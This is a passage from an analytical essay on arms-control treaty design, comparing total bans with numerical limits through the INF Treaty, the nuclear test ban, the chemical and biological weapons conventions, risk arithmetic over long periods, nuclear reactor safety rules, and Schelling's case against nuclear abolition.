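Both hazards that moved from a reduction target to a phase-out, CFCs and dental amalgam, had a substitute that users could live with. But a substitute is not enough by itself, since coal has one too now that solar and wind power are cheap in most countries. Who sells the substitute also matters. DuPont could earn money from the chemicals that replaced CFCs, whereas a coal-mining region usually loses its income when a power company switches to solar panels. Governments could compensate the region, as the ozone fund compensated developing countries, but replacing coal costs far more than replacing refrigerants.

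Bargaining and monitoring are easier when there are few producers, but this helps most when those producers can do without the hazardous technology. The nuclear treaties involved only two governments, yet either could stop the process by refusing to sign.

Members are more willing to tighten a treaty's limits when staying outside it puts a country at a disadvantage. A country that gave up CFCs under the Montreal Protocol did not lose its industry to a country outside the treaty, because that country would lose its customers among the members. By contrast, China faced no treaty limit while American and Russian nuclear weapons were capped. Its arsenal grew to about 600 warheads by 2025, and American officials increasingly treated this as a reason not to accept lower limits of their own.

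These are only a few cases, and the ozone protocol had all four advantages at once, so we cannot tell which mattered most. Drafters also cannot simply check for substitutes before choosing a target. DuPont abandoned its search for substitutes when regulation looked unlikely and resumed it when limits looked likely, so the prospect of a treaty helped produce the substitutes that later made a ban acceptable. Drafters have more control over the procedure. They can let members tighten a limit without ratifying a new treaty and give every exemption an expiry date so that its users have to justify keeping it.

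## Whether zero is easier to define and check than a limit

Governments will accept a tight limit only if they can check that others are keeping to it. Supporters of bans think zero is easier to check, and the difference can be large, because any Q that inspectors find proves a breach of Draft A's ban, while Draft B's limit requires them to establish the total.

Suppose a country has 100 sheds that could each hold a missile, and inspectors may open any 20. If the treaty bans missiles and the country hides two in separate sheds, the inspectors have about a 36 per cent chance of finding at least one, which would prove a violation. If the treaty allows ten missiles and the country has twelve in separate sheds, the inspectors would have to find eleven to prove a violation, and they have practically no chance of that.

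Negotiators can narrow this gap by making the country keep its ten lawful missiles, each with a serial number, in declared sheds. A missile anywhere else then proves a breach, as it would under a ban. But under a limit the country still has a lawful factory, test flights, crews and spare parts, all of which could support an illegal missile. A ban removes this cover, as long as nothing lawful looks like the banned thing.

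### Missiles: from 100 warheads to none

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any target in Western Europe. NATO responded by planning to station 572 American missiles there. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that neither country have any such missiles, but Moscow wanted to keep some. In October 1986 the two sides settled on 100 warheads each, with none in Europe. The following July, Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to give up the last 100, along with a class of shorter-range missiles.

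Under the 100-warhead plan, the United States wanted to station inspectors at missile factories and to search any site where missiles might be hidden. Once the Soviet Union accepted zero, the United States dropped the factory monitors and asked for far fewer inspections. "It is easier to detect cheating if there are no missiles around," an American spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*. Zero also let negotiators ban production and test flights. A country that kept some missiles would have needed test flights to check that the missiles still worked.

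American officials had another reason to want fewer inspections. The Soviet Union would have had the same right to search sensitive sites and private property in the United States, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988). The lighter regime was therefore partly a result of Washington's reluctance to be inspected, not only of the choice of zero.

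Factory monitoring soon returned anyway. In October 1987 Soviet negotiators disclosed that the first stages of the SS-20 and the SS-25, a long-range missile they were allowed to keep, were hard to tell apart by eye. The two countries therefore agreed that 30 American inspectors would monitor the Votkinsk plant that assembled the SS-25. The inspectors could scan every missile canister that left and open eight a year. Up to six times a year, the Soviet Union also had to open the roofs of SS-25 garages and bring out the missiles so American satellites could photograph them.

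The treaty worked well for the missiles it named. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, and inspections continued for another ten years. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* warned that this success should not inspire too much confidence in on-site inspection, because these weapons had little military importance.

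### How the missile treaty ended

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. From 2013 the United States complained that Russia had developed a cruise missile in this range, the 9M729. Russia eventually acknowledged the missile but said it could not fly further than 500 kilometres, so showing that the missile existed was not enough to prove a violation. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) suggested that Russia show it to American experts, who could judge its range partly from the size of its fuel tank. The treaty's commission met in November 2016 to discuss both countries' complaints but made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

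Russia also objected to American equipment that resembled banned missile systems: rocket boosters, drones and a missile-defence launcher in Romania. On ships, this type of launcher can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. According to Russia Matters, the United States replied that the land version could not, partly because it would need different software. Russia could not easily check this, because satellites cannot photograph software.

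In 1987 the negotiators avoided one such argument by naming the missiles to be destroyed. The Soviet Union held that its SS-23 had never flown 500 kilometres in a test, according to NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, but had to destroy it because the treaty listed it by name. A list of names is easy to apply but cannot include a missile that nobody has designed yet. The treaty relied on range for later types, and by then the inspections had ended.

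The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025), which draws partly on 21 interviews with negotiators and other experts, argues that ending a repeatedly violated treaty can be better than keeping it as "a monument to what can be ignored". But the missile dispute is weak evidence for preferring a limit, because a treaty that allowed 100 of these missiles would have needed the same definition of range, and inspectors would also have had to count the missiles.

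### Nuclear tests: from a size limit to zero

Governments have tried three kinds of rule on nuclear tests. The first, in the 1963 treaty, banned tests in the air, under water and in space but allowed them underground. Fallout from an open-air test drifts across borders, so other countries could detect it from a distance. Telling a small underground test from an earthquake was much harder, and the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. The nuclear powers continued to develop new weapons by testing underground (Hall 2026, *30 years later*).

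In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Seismologists now had to measure explosions as well as detect them. They estimate an explosion's yield, or size, from the strength of its seismic waves, but that strength also depends on the rock. Seismic magnitude rises by only about 0.8 when the yield grows tenfold, so an error of 0.4 in magnitude changes the yield estimate about threefold. Waves from the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, were stronger than those from an equal explosion in Nevada. An American analyst who used the Nevada scale could therefore mistake a lawful 150-kiloton test for one of more than 400 kilotons.

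The treaty stalled in the US Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, according to Michael Krepon's *The return of nuclear testing?* in Arms Control Wonk. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. The numerical limit could be checked, but the two governments needed 16 years and access to each other's test sites to make it work.

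Talks on a comprehensive ban began in Geneva in 1994. The five recognised nuclear powers called it "comprehensive" in public while they bargained in private over how large an explosion it should still allow. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, gives their early positions in its history of the talks:

| Country | Largest explosion it wanted to allow |
|---|---|
| **United States** | 1.8 kg of TNT |
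| **Britain** | About 45 kg |
| **Russia** | 10 tonnes |
| **France** | 100 to 300 tonnes |
| **China** | No figure proposed, but probably around 500 tonnes if the others insisted on a limit |

The highest figure is nearly 280,000 times the lowest. The American figure came from a safety standard. Designers counted a warhead as safe if an accident, such as a bullet striking it, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear release larger than the energy of 1.8 kg of TNT. American officials saw this figure as a margin of error around zero, but China rejected the definition, according to the Acronym Institute, a British research group. China also wanted to allow explosions for civil engineering.

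Verification was at first an argument for allowing small nuclear tests, because nobody could reliably check explosions that small, as supporters of the tests pointed out in 1994. The following year, opponents replied that preparations for a lawful small test would look much like preparations for a larger, illegal one at the same site. Two physicists, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, added that tests of 100 to 200 tonnes would help designers develop new weapons.

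In August 1995 a panel of scientists advising the American government concluded that tests below a kiloton would do little to keep existing weapons safe. The Independent reported that President Clinton then rejected a Pentagon request to allow tests of up to 500 tonnes, a day after France had also backed a total ban. In his *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* (1995), Clinton said he wanted a "zero yield" treaty to secure the strongest possible ban.

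Verification was only part of the reason negotiators chose zero. The five nuclear powers were deadlocked over how large a test to allow, the non-nuclear states opposed any exception, and French plans for a last series of tests had set off protests around the world. Zero was attractive because nobody had to bargain over a limit. It still favoured some countries over others, since those with advanced computer simulations needed tests less.

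The negotiators also had to decide which activities to ban. Indonesia wanted to ban computer simulations of tests, and Germany and Sweden wanted to ban preparations for a test. Several governments objected that preparations would be hard to define and to distinguish from lawful work. The treaty of September 1996 bans all nuclear explosions but does not define one. The nuclear powers still conduct "subcritical" experiments, in which scientists blow up small amounts of plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. From outside, the tunnels used for these experiments look much like a site for banned tests.

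### What the monitoring network can detect

The test ban's monitoring network has more than 300 planned stations, most of them already working. They record waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. Large tests were hard to hide even before the network existed. UNIDIR recounts that in October 1993 VERTIC, a small British group, used public satellite images and seismic data to locate a Chinese test within hours. The Chinese government suggested it was an earthquake but admitted the test the next day.

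Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the network, says it can detect explosions equivalent to 551 tons of TNT (500 metric tonnes) or more, according to Newsbomb's *Οι ΗΠΑ αποκάλυψαν νέες λεπτομέρειες για τη φερόμενη πυρηνική δοκιμή της Κίνας*. Below that level, the evidence is often ambiguous. In February 2026 the United States released details of what it called a secret Chinese test on 22 June 2020. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from China's Lop Nur test site, about 720 kilometres away. Christopher Yeaw, an American official, said it was very unlikely to be anything but an explosion.

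Independent experts were less sure. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic institute, found the wave pattern consistent with an explosion, but he told NPR that the signal was weak and came from a single station, so a natural cause was still possible (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). Floyd's organisation had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart and said it could not determine the cause from these data alone. China called the accusation groundless.

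Yeaw believes China muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber, a method called decoupling. In an American experiment in 1966, a cavity in salt weakened the seismic signal about 70-fold. That is close to the best case for a cheat, who would also have to dig the chamber unnoticed. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, explains that the experiment imitated the kind of test the United States accuses China of conducting.

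The Lop Nur tremor might have caused less of a quarrel under a 500-tonne limit, because a small explosion would have been lawful, whereas under a total ban even a barely detectable event was a possible breach. But if China did muffle an explosion, Washington and Beijing would have argued under a limit about its true size, as Washington and Moscow did in the 1970s and 1980s.

Inspectors could look for radioactive traces at Lop Nur if the treaty were in force. By August 2026, 179 states had ratified it (Gungor, 2026, *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*), but nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it takes effect had not. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified it, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 (The Korea Times, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon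 states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

States have nevertheless carried out fewer than a dozen known tests since 1996, after more than 2,000 before then. Voluntary moratoria and a network that would expose any large test have helped nearly halt testing, even though the ban is not yet law. This restraint is under strain. Late in 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of testing and said he had told the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis". Russia replied that it would test only if the United States did so first, as AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning to US* (2026) reports.

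### Chemical weapons and the last 2 per cent

The United States also tried to keep some of its chemical weapons. In September 1989 President George H. W. Bush told the UN that it would destroy 98 per cent of its stock within eight years of a global treaty taking effect, if the Soviet Union joined. It would keep the last 2 per cent, about 500 tons, until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined. This would have given the United States something to bargain with. But one hostile government could have kept the American stock lawful for ever by staying out, and other countries could have asked for a reserve of their own.

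Bush dropped the condition on 13 May 1991, soon after the Gulf War, and also gave up the right to use chemical weapons in retaliation. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. Its members may not develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons under any circumstances.

Drafters could not define chemical weapons just by listing poisons, because industry uses many of the same chemicals. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water but has also killed soldiers and civilians. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore covers any toxic chemical unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. This definition also covers new poisons, but an inspector who finds a tank of chlorine has to judge what the owner intends to do with it.

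Even this ban includes a numerical limit, like the imaginary annex to Draft A. A member may hold up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, such as sarin and mustard agent, for medicine, research and protection against attack. A chemist with a small sample of sarin is therefore not necessarily breaking the law, and inspectors have to check how much of these chemicals a member holds and how it uses them.

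UNIDIR calls the convention's inspection rules the most intrusive in multilateral arms control up to that time. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit them. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of almost any site on another member's territory. No member has publicly made such a demand, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

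The system worked very well for declared weapons. Governments destroyed all 72,304 tonnes under OPCW supervision, and the United States eliminated the last of them in Kentucky in July 2023, 11 years after its final deadline. The process was slow, but it suited inspectors because they could watch workers empty each shell.

The convention did less about weapons that governments hid. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. In 2025, after the Assad government fell, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have had links to the chemical programme, far more than Syria had declared. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in March 2018, less than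 six months after Russia had finished destroying its declared stock.

Sarin traces on a battlefield are very good evidence of a breach because nobody has a lawful reason to spread sarin there. But this evidence comes after people have died. A rule under which a single detection proves a breach helps identify offenders and may deter some, but it does not make a small hidden stock much easier to find before it is used.

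### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar ban but no inspection system. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto. When the convention entered into force in 1975, the Soviet Union was already breaking it. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons that included anthrax, plague and smallpox, both at military sites and under the cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat.

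In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and many foreign scientists found this plausible. The West learned the true scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. For almost two decades, other governments could not prove that one of the largest such programmes was in breach, even though biological weapons were banned entirely.

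The lack of inspectors partly explains this failure, but the technology would have made their work difficult. Scientists study dangerous germs to make vaccines, and a vaccine factory uses fermenters that could also grow germs for a weapon. A stock of germs can be very small because a few grams are enough to grow more. An inspector who finds anthrax in a laboratory freezer can't tell whether it is meant for a weapon without knowing what the laboratory is for.

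After the Gulf War in 1991, UN inspectors could search almost anywhere in Iraq, yet Iraq did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995. An important clue was that it had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. To prove a breach of a total ban, the inspectors had to do the kind of accounting that people associate with limits.

Negotiators tried to add inspections to the convention from 1995, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would probably miss a careful cheater while exposing the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. That worry is reasonable for such a dual-use technology, but without inspections, members have little way to reassure one another that their research is defensive.

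### Why nobody can inspect a lower risk

A treaty could set the target directly as a risk, for example an annual chance of catastrophe below 1 per cent. That is close to what people want from a reduction treaty, but nobody could use the record of catastrophes to check it. If the risk were really 1 per cent every year, the chance of n years passing without a catastrophe would be 0.99ⁿ. To reject a risk that high with 95 per cent confidence, a statistician has to wait until this chance falls to 5 per cent:

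0.99ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298 years

For an annual risk of 0.1 per cent, the wait is about 2,994 years. Dividing three by the annual risk gives roughly the same figure. The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same for centuries, which is very unlikely for any modern technology.

Countries have gone 81 years without using a nuclear weapon in war. By the same method, that record is compatible with an annual risk of up to about 3.6 per cent. It is even harder to tell whether a treaty has reduced the risk. If a treaty halved an annual risk of 1 per cent, the chance of 50 years without nuclear use would rise from about 61 per cent to 78 per cent, so 50 such years would be only slight evidence that the treaty had worked. The record is no help in judging the risk of human extinction, because people can only observe a record in which extinction has not happened.

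Analysts can study near misses, which are more common than disasters, and estimate how likely each was to become one. These estimates are useful, but rival governments would dispute them, particularly if a high figure obliged one of them to disarm. The difficulty also applies only to rare events. Hundreds of people die on Sweden's roads each year, so the country can check its progress on road safety annually.

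Drafters therefore limit things they can count, such as missiles, tonnes or explosions, and hope that the risk falls with the count. The count can miss part of the danger, as SALT I's limit on launchers did and a cap on AI training computation could. It can also understate a treaty's benefit. The missiles destroyed under the 1987 treaty carried a small share of the two countries' warheads, but they included American Pershing IIs that could hit Soviet targets within about ten minutes. Removing them gave commanders in a crisis more time to check whether a warning was false.

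A target of zero has the same weakness, since it too applies to something inspectors can recognise. The 1987 treaty allowed missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. It also let both countries remove the nuclear warheads before crushing or burning the missiles, partly because American negotiators thought the destruction of warheads would be too difficult to verify. Inspectors could confirm that no missiles of the banned types remained at the declared sites, but the two countries kept the nuclear material those missiles had carried.

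## Whether a reduced risk is low enough, and whether zero is stable

Even if inspectors could measure how far a treaty had lowered the risk of catastrophe, governments would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was low enough. A small annual risk becomes a large one if people live with it for long enough. If the risk is p every year, the chance of getting through n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ:

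| Annual risk | Chance of escape over 100 years | Over 500 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 per cent** | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| **0.5 per cent** | 61% | 8% | 0.7% |
| **0.1 per cent** | 90% | 61% | 37% |

A catastrophe is about as likely over a thousand years at an annual risk of 0.1 per cent as over a century at 1 per cent. At any constant annual risk above zero, the chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches zero over time. Supporters of prevention conclude that a treaty that holds the risk at a constant level, however low, only postpones the catastrophe.

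### Hellman's proof and the case it left out

The best-known version of this argument concerns nuclear war. In *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985), the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman described a world with two possible states, armed defence and global war. He pointed out that the world had entered global war in 1914 and 1939 and returned to armed defence both times, but he assumed that it would not return from a nuclear war.

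Hellman chose this assumption because engineers plan for the worst case when lives are at stake, and he accepted that some of the evidence for it was disputed. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, classifies nuclear war as a global catastrophe that would not threaten humanity's existence. If that is right, people could recover and learn from a nuclear war, though only after terrible losses.

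Hellman compared relying on nuclear weapons to playing Russian roulette. Someone who pulls the trigger of a six-chambered revolver 20 times, spinning the cylinder each time, has a 97.4 per cent chance of dying. With 600 chambers, the player lasts longer but still dies eventually. Hellman counted every crisis, small war and false alarm as another pull of the trigger. He concluded that a third world war was mathematically certain unless people stopped playing, even if the probability "varies with time".

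That last claim is mistaken. Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, showed that if the annual risk falls by the same proportion every year, the chance that war ever happens stays below 100 per cent, whatever the starting risk. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent a year for ten years, 0.5 per cent a year for the next ten, and half as much again in each later decade. The yearly risks then add up to

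10% + 5% + 2.5% + 1.25% + … = 20%

and the chance of escaping for ever is about e^(−0.2), or 82 per cent. In general, people have some chance of escaping for ever if the yearly risks have a finite sum and no single year makes disaster certain. A constant risk has an infinite sum.

The risk has to keep falling towards zero, however. Avenhaus and colleagues also found that war becomes certain in the long run if the percentage reductions themselves shrink at a constant rate. For example, a government might cut a 1 per cent risk by 10 per cent in the first year, by 9 per cent in the next, by 8.1 per cent after that, and so on. The risk would then level off at about 0.36 per cent a year, and the cumulative chance of war would keep rising towards certainty. A treaty would follow roughly this path if its members made the easy cuts first and then ran out of things they were willing to give up.

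In The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), the political scientist Joseph Nye defended a policy of reduction by assuming that the risk would keep falling. He quoted Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb and calculated that a 1 per cent annual risk, if it fell by a fifth each year, would add up to only 5 per cent over all time. Nye thought people could live moral lives with that probability, because they owe future generations roughly the same chance of survival as their own, and nobody can offer a life without risk. But Garwin's figure requires the risk to fall by almost nine-tenths in ten years, without a setback. American and Russian warhead limits stopped tightening after 2010 and lapsed in 2026, so recent history gives little reason to expect such a steady decline.

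Nye also objected to comparing wars with coin tosses, because the risk in one year depends on what happened the year before. He thought nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had brought it so close in 1962. The criticism is fair, but one can still multiply together the chances of getting through each year, given everything that has happened up to then. If the yearly risk never drops below some fixed level above zero, catastrophe is still certain eventually. Nye's point therefore helps only if frightened governments make lasting changes. Any later reduction must also be weighed against the risk of the crisis itself. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even, and a single year at one in three is as dangerous as about 40 years at 1 per cent.

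### How much "in the end" matters

Both sides of this dispute made claims about what happens over infinite time, which are poor guides for a treaty. Suppose the risk of catastrophe were 1 per cent in the first year, 1/2 per cent in the second, 1/3 per cent in the third, and so on. These risks have an infinite sum, so catastrophe is certain eventually. Yet the chance of getting through the first million years would be about 87 per cent.

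Over a century, early cuts matter more than whether the risk ever reaches zero. In the example that gives an 82 per cent chance of escape, half the danger comes in the first ten years. If governments halved the risk three times and then left it at 0.125 per cent a year, the chance of escape over the first century would still be about 77 per cent. If they instead held out for a perfect ban and took 20 years to get it, with the risk at 1 per cent a year until then, they would have an 82 per cent chance of reaching the ban and no risk afterwards. Halving the risk every decade for ever gives the same chance of escape.

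Governments may not have to choose between prevention and reduction. Hellman added a third state to his model, a "world beyond war" from which nobody would return to armed rivalry. If each year there is a 3 per cent chance of reaching that world and a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war, the chance of reaching it before a war is 75 per cent. Halving the annual risk of war raises this to about 86 per cent. A reduction treaty can therefore help people who want prevention, provided it does not make prevention less likely.

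We cannot tell from the years without a nuclear war which of these paths the world is on. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) suggests that forecasters could in theory estimate the overall risk of nuclear conflict and the effect of particular measures, though Scouras discusses how hard it is to determine how cutting weapons affects the risk.

### How nuclear power lives with the risk that remains

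Governments already accept a continuing risk of disaster from nuclear reactors. In *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, a handout for his students, Hellman (2012) estimates that a 1 per cent annual risk of full-scale nuclear war is as dangerous as 10,000 modern nuclear power plants. This implies that designers aim for roughly a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per plant each year, far below any common estimate of the risk of nuclear war.

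The main treaty on reactor accidents is the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, which covers civil power plants on land. Its aims are to prevent accidents and to limit the harm from any that happen, so its drafters evidently expected some. Members must review the safety of their existing plants and urgently make all "reasonably practicable" improvements. If they cannot bring a plant up to standard, they must plan to shut it down, but may consider energy needs and economic costs when choosing the date. The convention has no inspectors or penalties. Every three years, each member submits a report on its own plants and answers questions from the others.

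The convention does not specify how much risk is acceptable, but regulators and advisers have. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that, for people living near a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than a thousandth of the risk from all other accidents. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency recommended that an existing reactor should suffer severe core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and that large releases of radiation should be at least ten times rarer.

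These goals sound strict for one reactor but less so for the world. If 400 reactors, slightly fewer than exist today, all just met them, severe core damage would happen somewhere about every 25 years. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one such accident would be 70 per cent, and the chance of a large release about 11 per cent. The actual record is worse. Reactor cores melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, at Chernobyl in 1986 and in three units at Fukushima in 2011. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, which makes one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. Five meltdowns are too few for a precise rate, and a single tsunami caused three of them, but nothing in the record suggests that the world's reactors as a whole have met the goal.

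After Fukushima, Switzerland tried to bring the convention closer to prevention. In December 2013 it proposed an amendment requiring designers of new plants to aim to avoid any release that would contaminate land outside the plant for a long time. Owners would also have had to apply this aim to existing plants when deciding on improvements. The amendment sought to prevent one consequence of an accident and did not ban reactors. It would have pressed countries with many old plants to pay for expensive changes or close the plants.

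The United States led the opposition, arguing that ratification could take many years and leave members under different rules. An amendment would take effect only after three-quarters of the members had accepted it, and it would bind only those that had. The concern was reasonable, but the cost of rebuilding old plants gave the owners of large fleets another reason to object.

In February 2015 the members met in Vienna and adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus instead. Under it, designers of new plants should aim to avoid early releases of radiation and releases large enough to require long-term protective measures. Owners of existing plants should assess them regularly and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time. The declaration comes close to a mixed target, with a strict aim for new reactors and continued improvement for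 existing ones. Members agreed on it quickly and promised to report on it, but a government that ignores it does not break the law.

The regime is tolerable mainly because people can survive a reactor accident and learn from it. Fukushima forced some 150,000 people from their homes, and regulators in many countries then ordered protection against floods and power failures that they had thought unlikely. Hellman's argument does not apply to such a disaster, because the world survives it. Even so, some countries have decided that the remaining risk is too high, including Germany, which shut its last three reactors in April 2023.

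### When people know where the danger starts

Governments could choose a limit more easily if they knew of a level below which they were safe, because they could then treat everything above it as the hazard to prevent. Barrett had predicted that co-operation would normally collapse without this knowledge. He and Astrid Dannenberg tested this prediction with 400 German students in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012).

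The students played in groups of ten. Each had €20 that they could lose but not spend, and another €11 for buying up to 20 tokens for the group. The first ten tokens cost 10 cents each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every token contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 tokens, a catastrophe occurred and every member lost €15. Before contributing, the players could propose a target for the group and pledge a contribution, but nobody had to keep a pledge.

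If every player contributed 15 tokens, the group reached 150 and each player got €32.50. If nobody contributed, each got €16. A player who expected the others to contribute their share had a strong reason to do the same, because holding back one expensive token would save 95 cents but lose €15. Most groups that knew the threshold avoided the catastrophe.

In other groups, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 tokens, and the players learned it only after they had contributed. They could still have guaranteed their safety by contributing all 200 tokens, which would have left each of them with €30. But once the group had passed 100, each further token reduced the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the player who contributed it. With the usual 5 cents back, the player got 20 cents for an expensive token that cost €1. Each player therefore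 had an interest in stopping, although the token was worth €2 to the group as a whole. Almost all these groups contributed too little and suffered the catastrophe. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which ranged from €10 to €20 in some groups, did far less harm.

The players with an uncertain threshold tended to propose more for the group than they pledged themselves, and then to contribute less than they pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg likened this to climate talks, where governments agree on an ambitious common goal and then act as if they did not believe in the danger.

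*Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014) varied how uncertain the threshold was, again with groups of ten. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range of possible thresholds was narrow but almost never when it was wide, and behaviour changed sharply at a dividing line between the two. With the payoffs of the earlier experiment, the line falls at a range of about 16 tokens, because at that width buying an expensive token reduces the expected loss by about as much as the token costs. Better science might therefore do nothing for co-operation for years, then suddenly make it possible once the range is narrow enough.

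These experiments show that people can understand a shared danger, agree in good faith on a goal and still fail to act on it. They are weaker evidence about how governments would behave. The students had equal resources, risked a few euros and played among strangers, whereas states differ greatly in power, deal with one another for decades, and can punish or compensate one another through trade and aid. The players also knew the exact range and the odds, which governments rarely do. Finally, every player's tokens were equally useful. Like the model of who joins a treaty, that setup does not fit a weapon that only a few states own.

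The players in the first groups co-operated because catastrophe actually began at 150 tokens, so the experiments also don't show that a clear legal line, such as a total ban, would work on its own. A treaty can set a precise limit, but if disaster does not start there, a state that exceeds it slightly will expect only slightly more danger, and the treaty will need some other way to stop that state.

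### Schelling's objection to zero

The arithmetic so far assumes that zero, once reached, is permanent. Hellman acknowledges that some people accept the present nuclear risk because they fear that the proposed changes would increase it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on conflict, gave the best-known reason for this fear. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he complained that supporters of abolition hardly ever asked what would happen if disarmed countries went to war.

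Schelling pointed out that nobody had nuclear weapons in 1939, yet the United States invented, built and used them before the war was over. The first two took about five years to build, but a country that had made such weapons before might need only a few weeks. He compared this with Switzerland, which in one sense has no army but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. In his view, the important question is how many weapons a government could assemble and how quickly, and no treaty can reduce that capacity to zero because people would still know how to build them.

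He also argued that in a crisis, each disarmed government would have to assume that its rivals were about to rebuild, so each would hurry to rebuild first. The winner could destroy its rival's laboratories and plutonium stores, or threaten to attack unless the rival let inspectors in to dismantle them. The gain from a few secret weapons is therefore largest at zero. If two countries have 100 well-protected warheads each, one that secretly builds ten more still cannot attack without being destroyed. A country that secretly builds ten when neither has any gains a monopoly.

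Schelling concluded that former nuclear powers would keep hair-trigger plans to rebuild their weapons and that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis". He favoured large cuts in the American and Russian arsenals but wanted to keep the stability he thought had come from mutual deterrence and a taboo on using the weapons. He counted about eight wars in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them.

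The argument that low numbers are more stable than zero is strongest for weapons that can decide a war in small numbers. A country that secretly made a few thousand landmines would gain very little, and even hidden stocks of nerve gas have not set off a race to rebuild chemical arsenals. The argument also holds only if the weapons are hard to destroy. Two countries that each kept ten warheads in a single bunker would have much the same reason to strike first as two countries with none.

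### Inspection and warning time

Schelling thought a responsible government would keep some nuclear material hidden, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer. Alex Bollfrass, who worked on disarmament at the Stimson Center, replied in *Freezer Burn, Part I* (2009) that hiding the material is only part of a cheat's problem. He considered three ways to cheat. A country could take material from a declared store, but inspectors would notice at once. It could build a secret factory, but they would probably find it fairly soon. Or it could keep back some of its old stock from the beginning, which only the nine nuclear-armed states could do.

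The German political scientist Harald Müller argues in *Icon off the mark* (2017) that a government secretly keeping plutonium would have to guard it closely, keep a team of experts and let them practise rebuilding a weapon. These activities would leave traces, and inspectors in a disarmed world would have much greater powers to look for them than they have now.

Bollfrass concedes that two countries, the United States and Russia, could still cheat. They made so much nuclear material during the Cold War that even thorough accounting would leave several hundred bombs' worth uncertain, and either could probably hide enough for several dozen. He recommends a remedy that the physicist Steve Fetter proposed in 1996, in which governments exchange records of their stocks while they still have thousands of warheads and little reason to lie, then spend years checking the records against one another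 and against old satellite photographs. This would reduce the uncertainty about the two countries but not remove it. Under this plan, abolition depends on a long period of reduction with good record-keeping.

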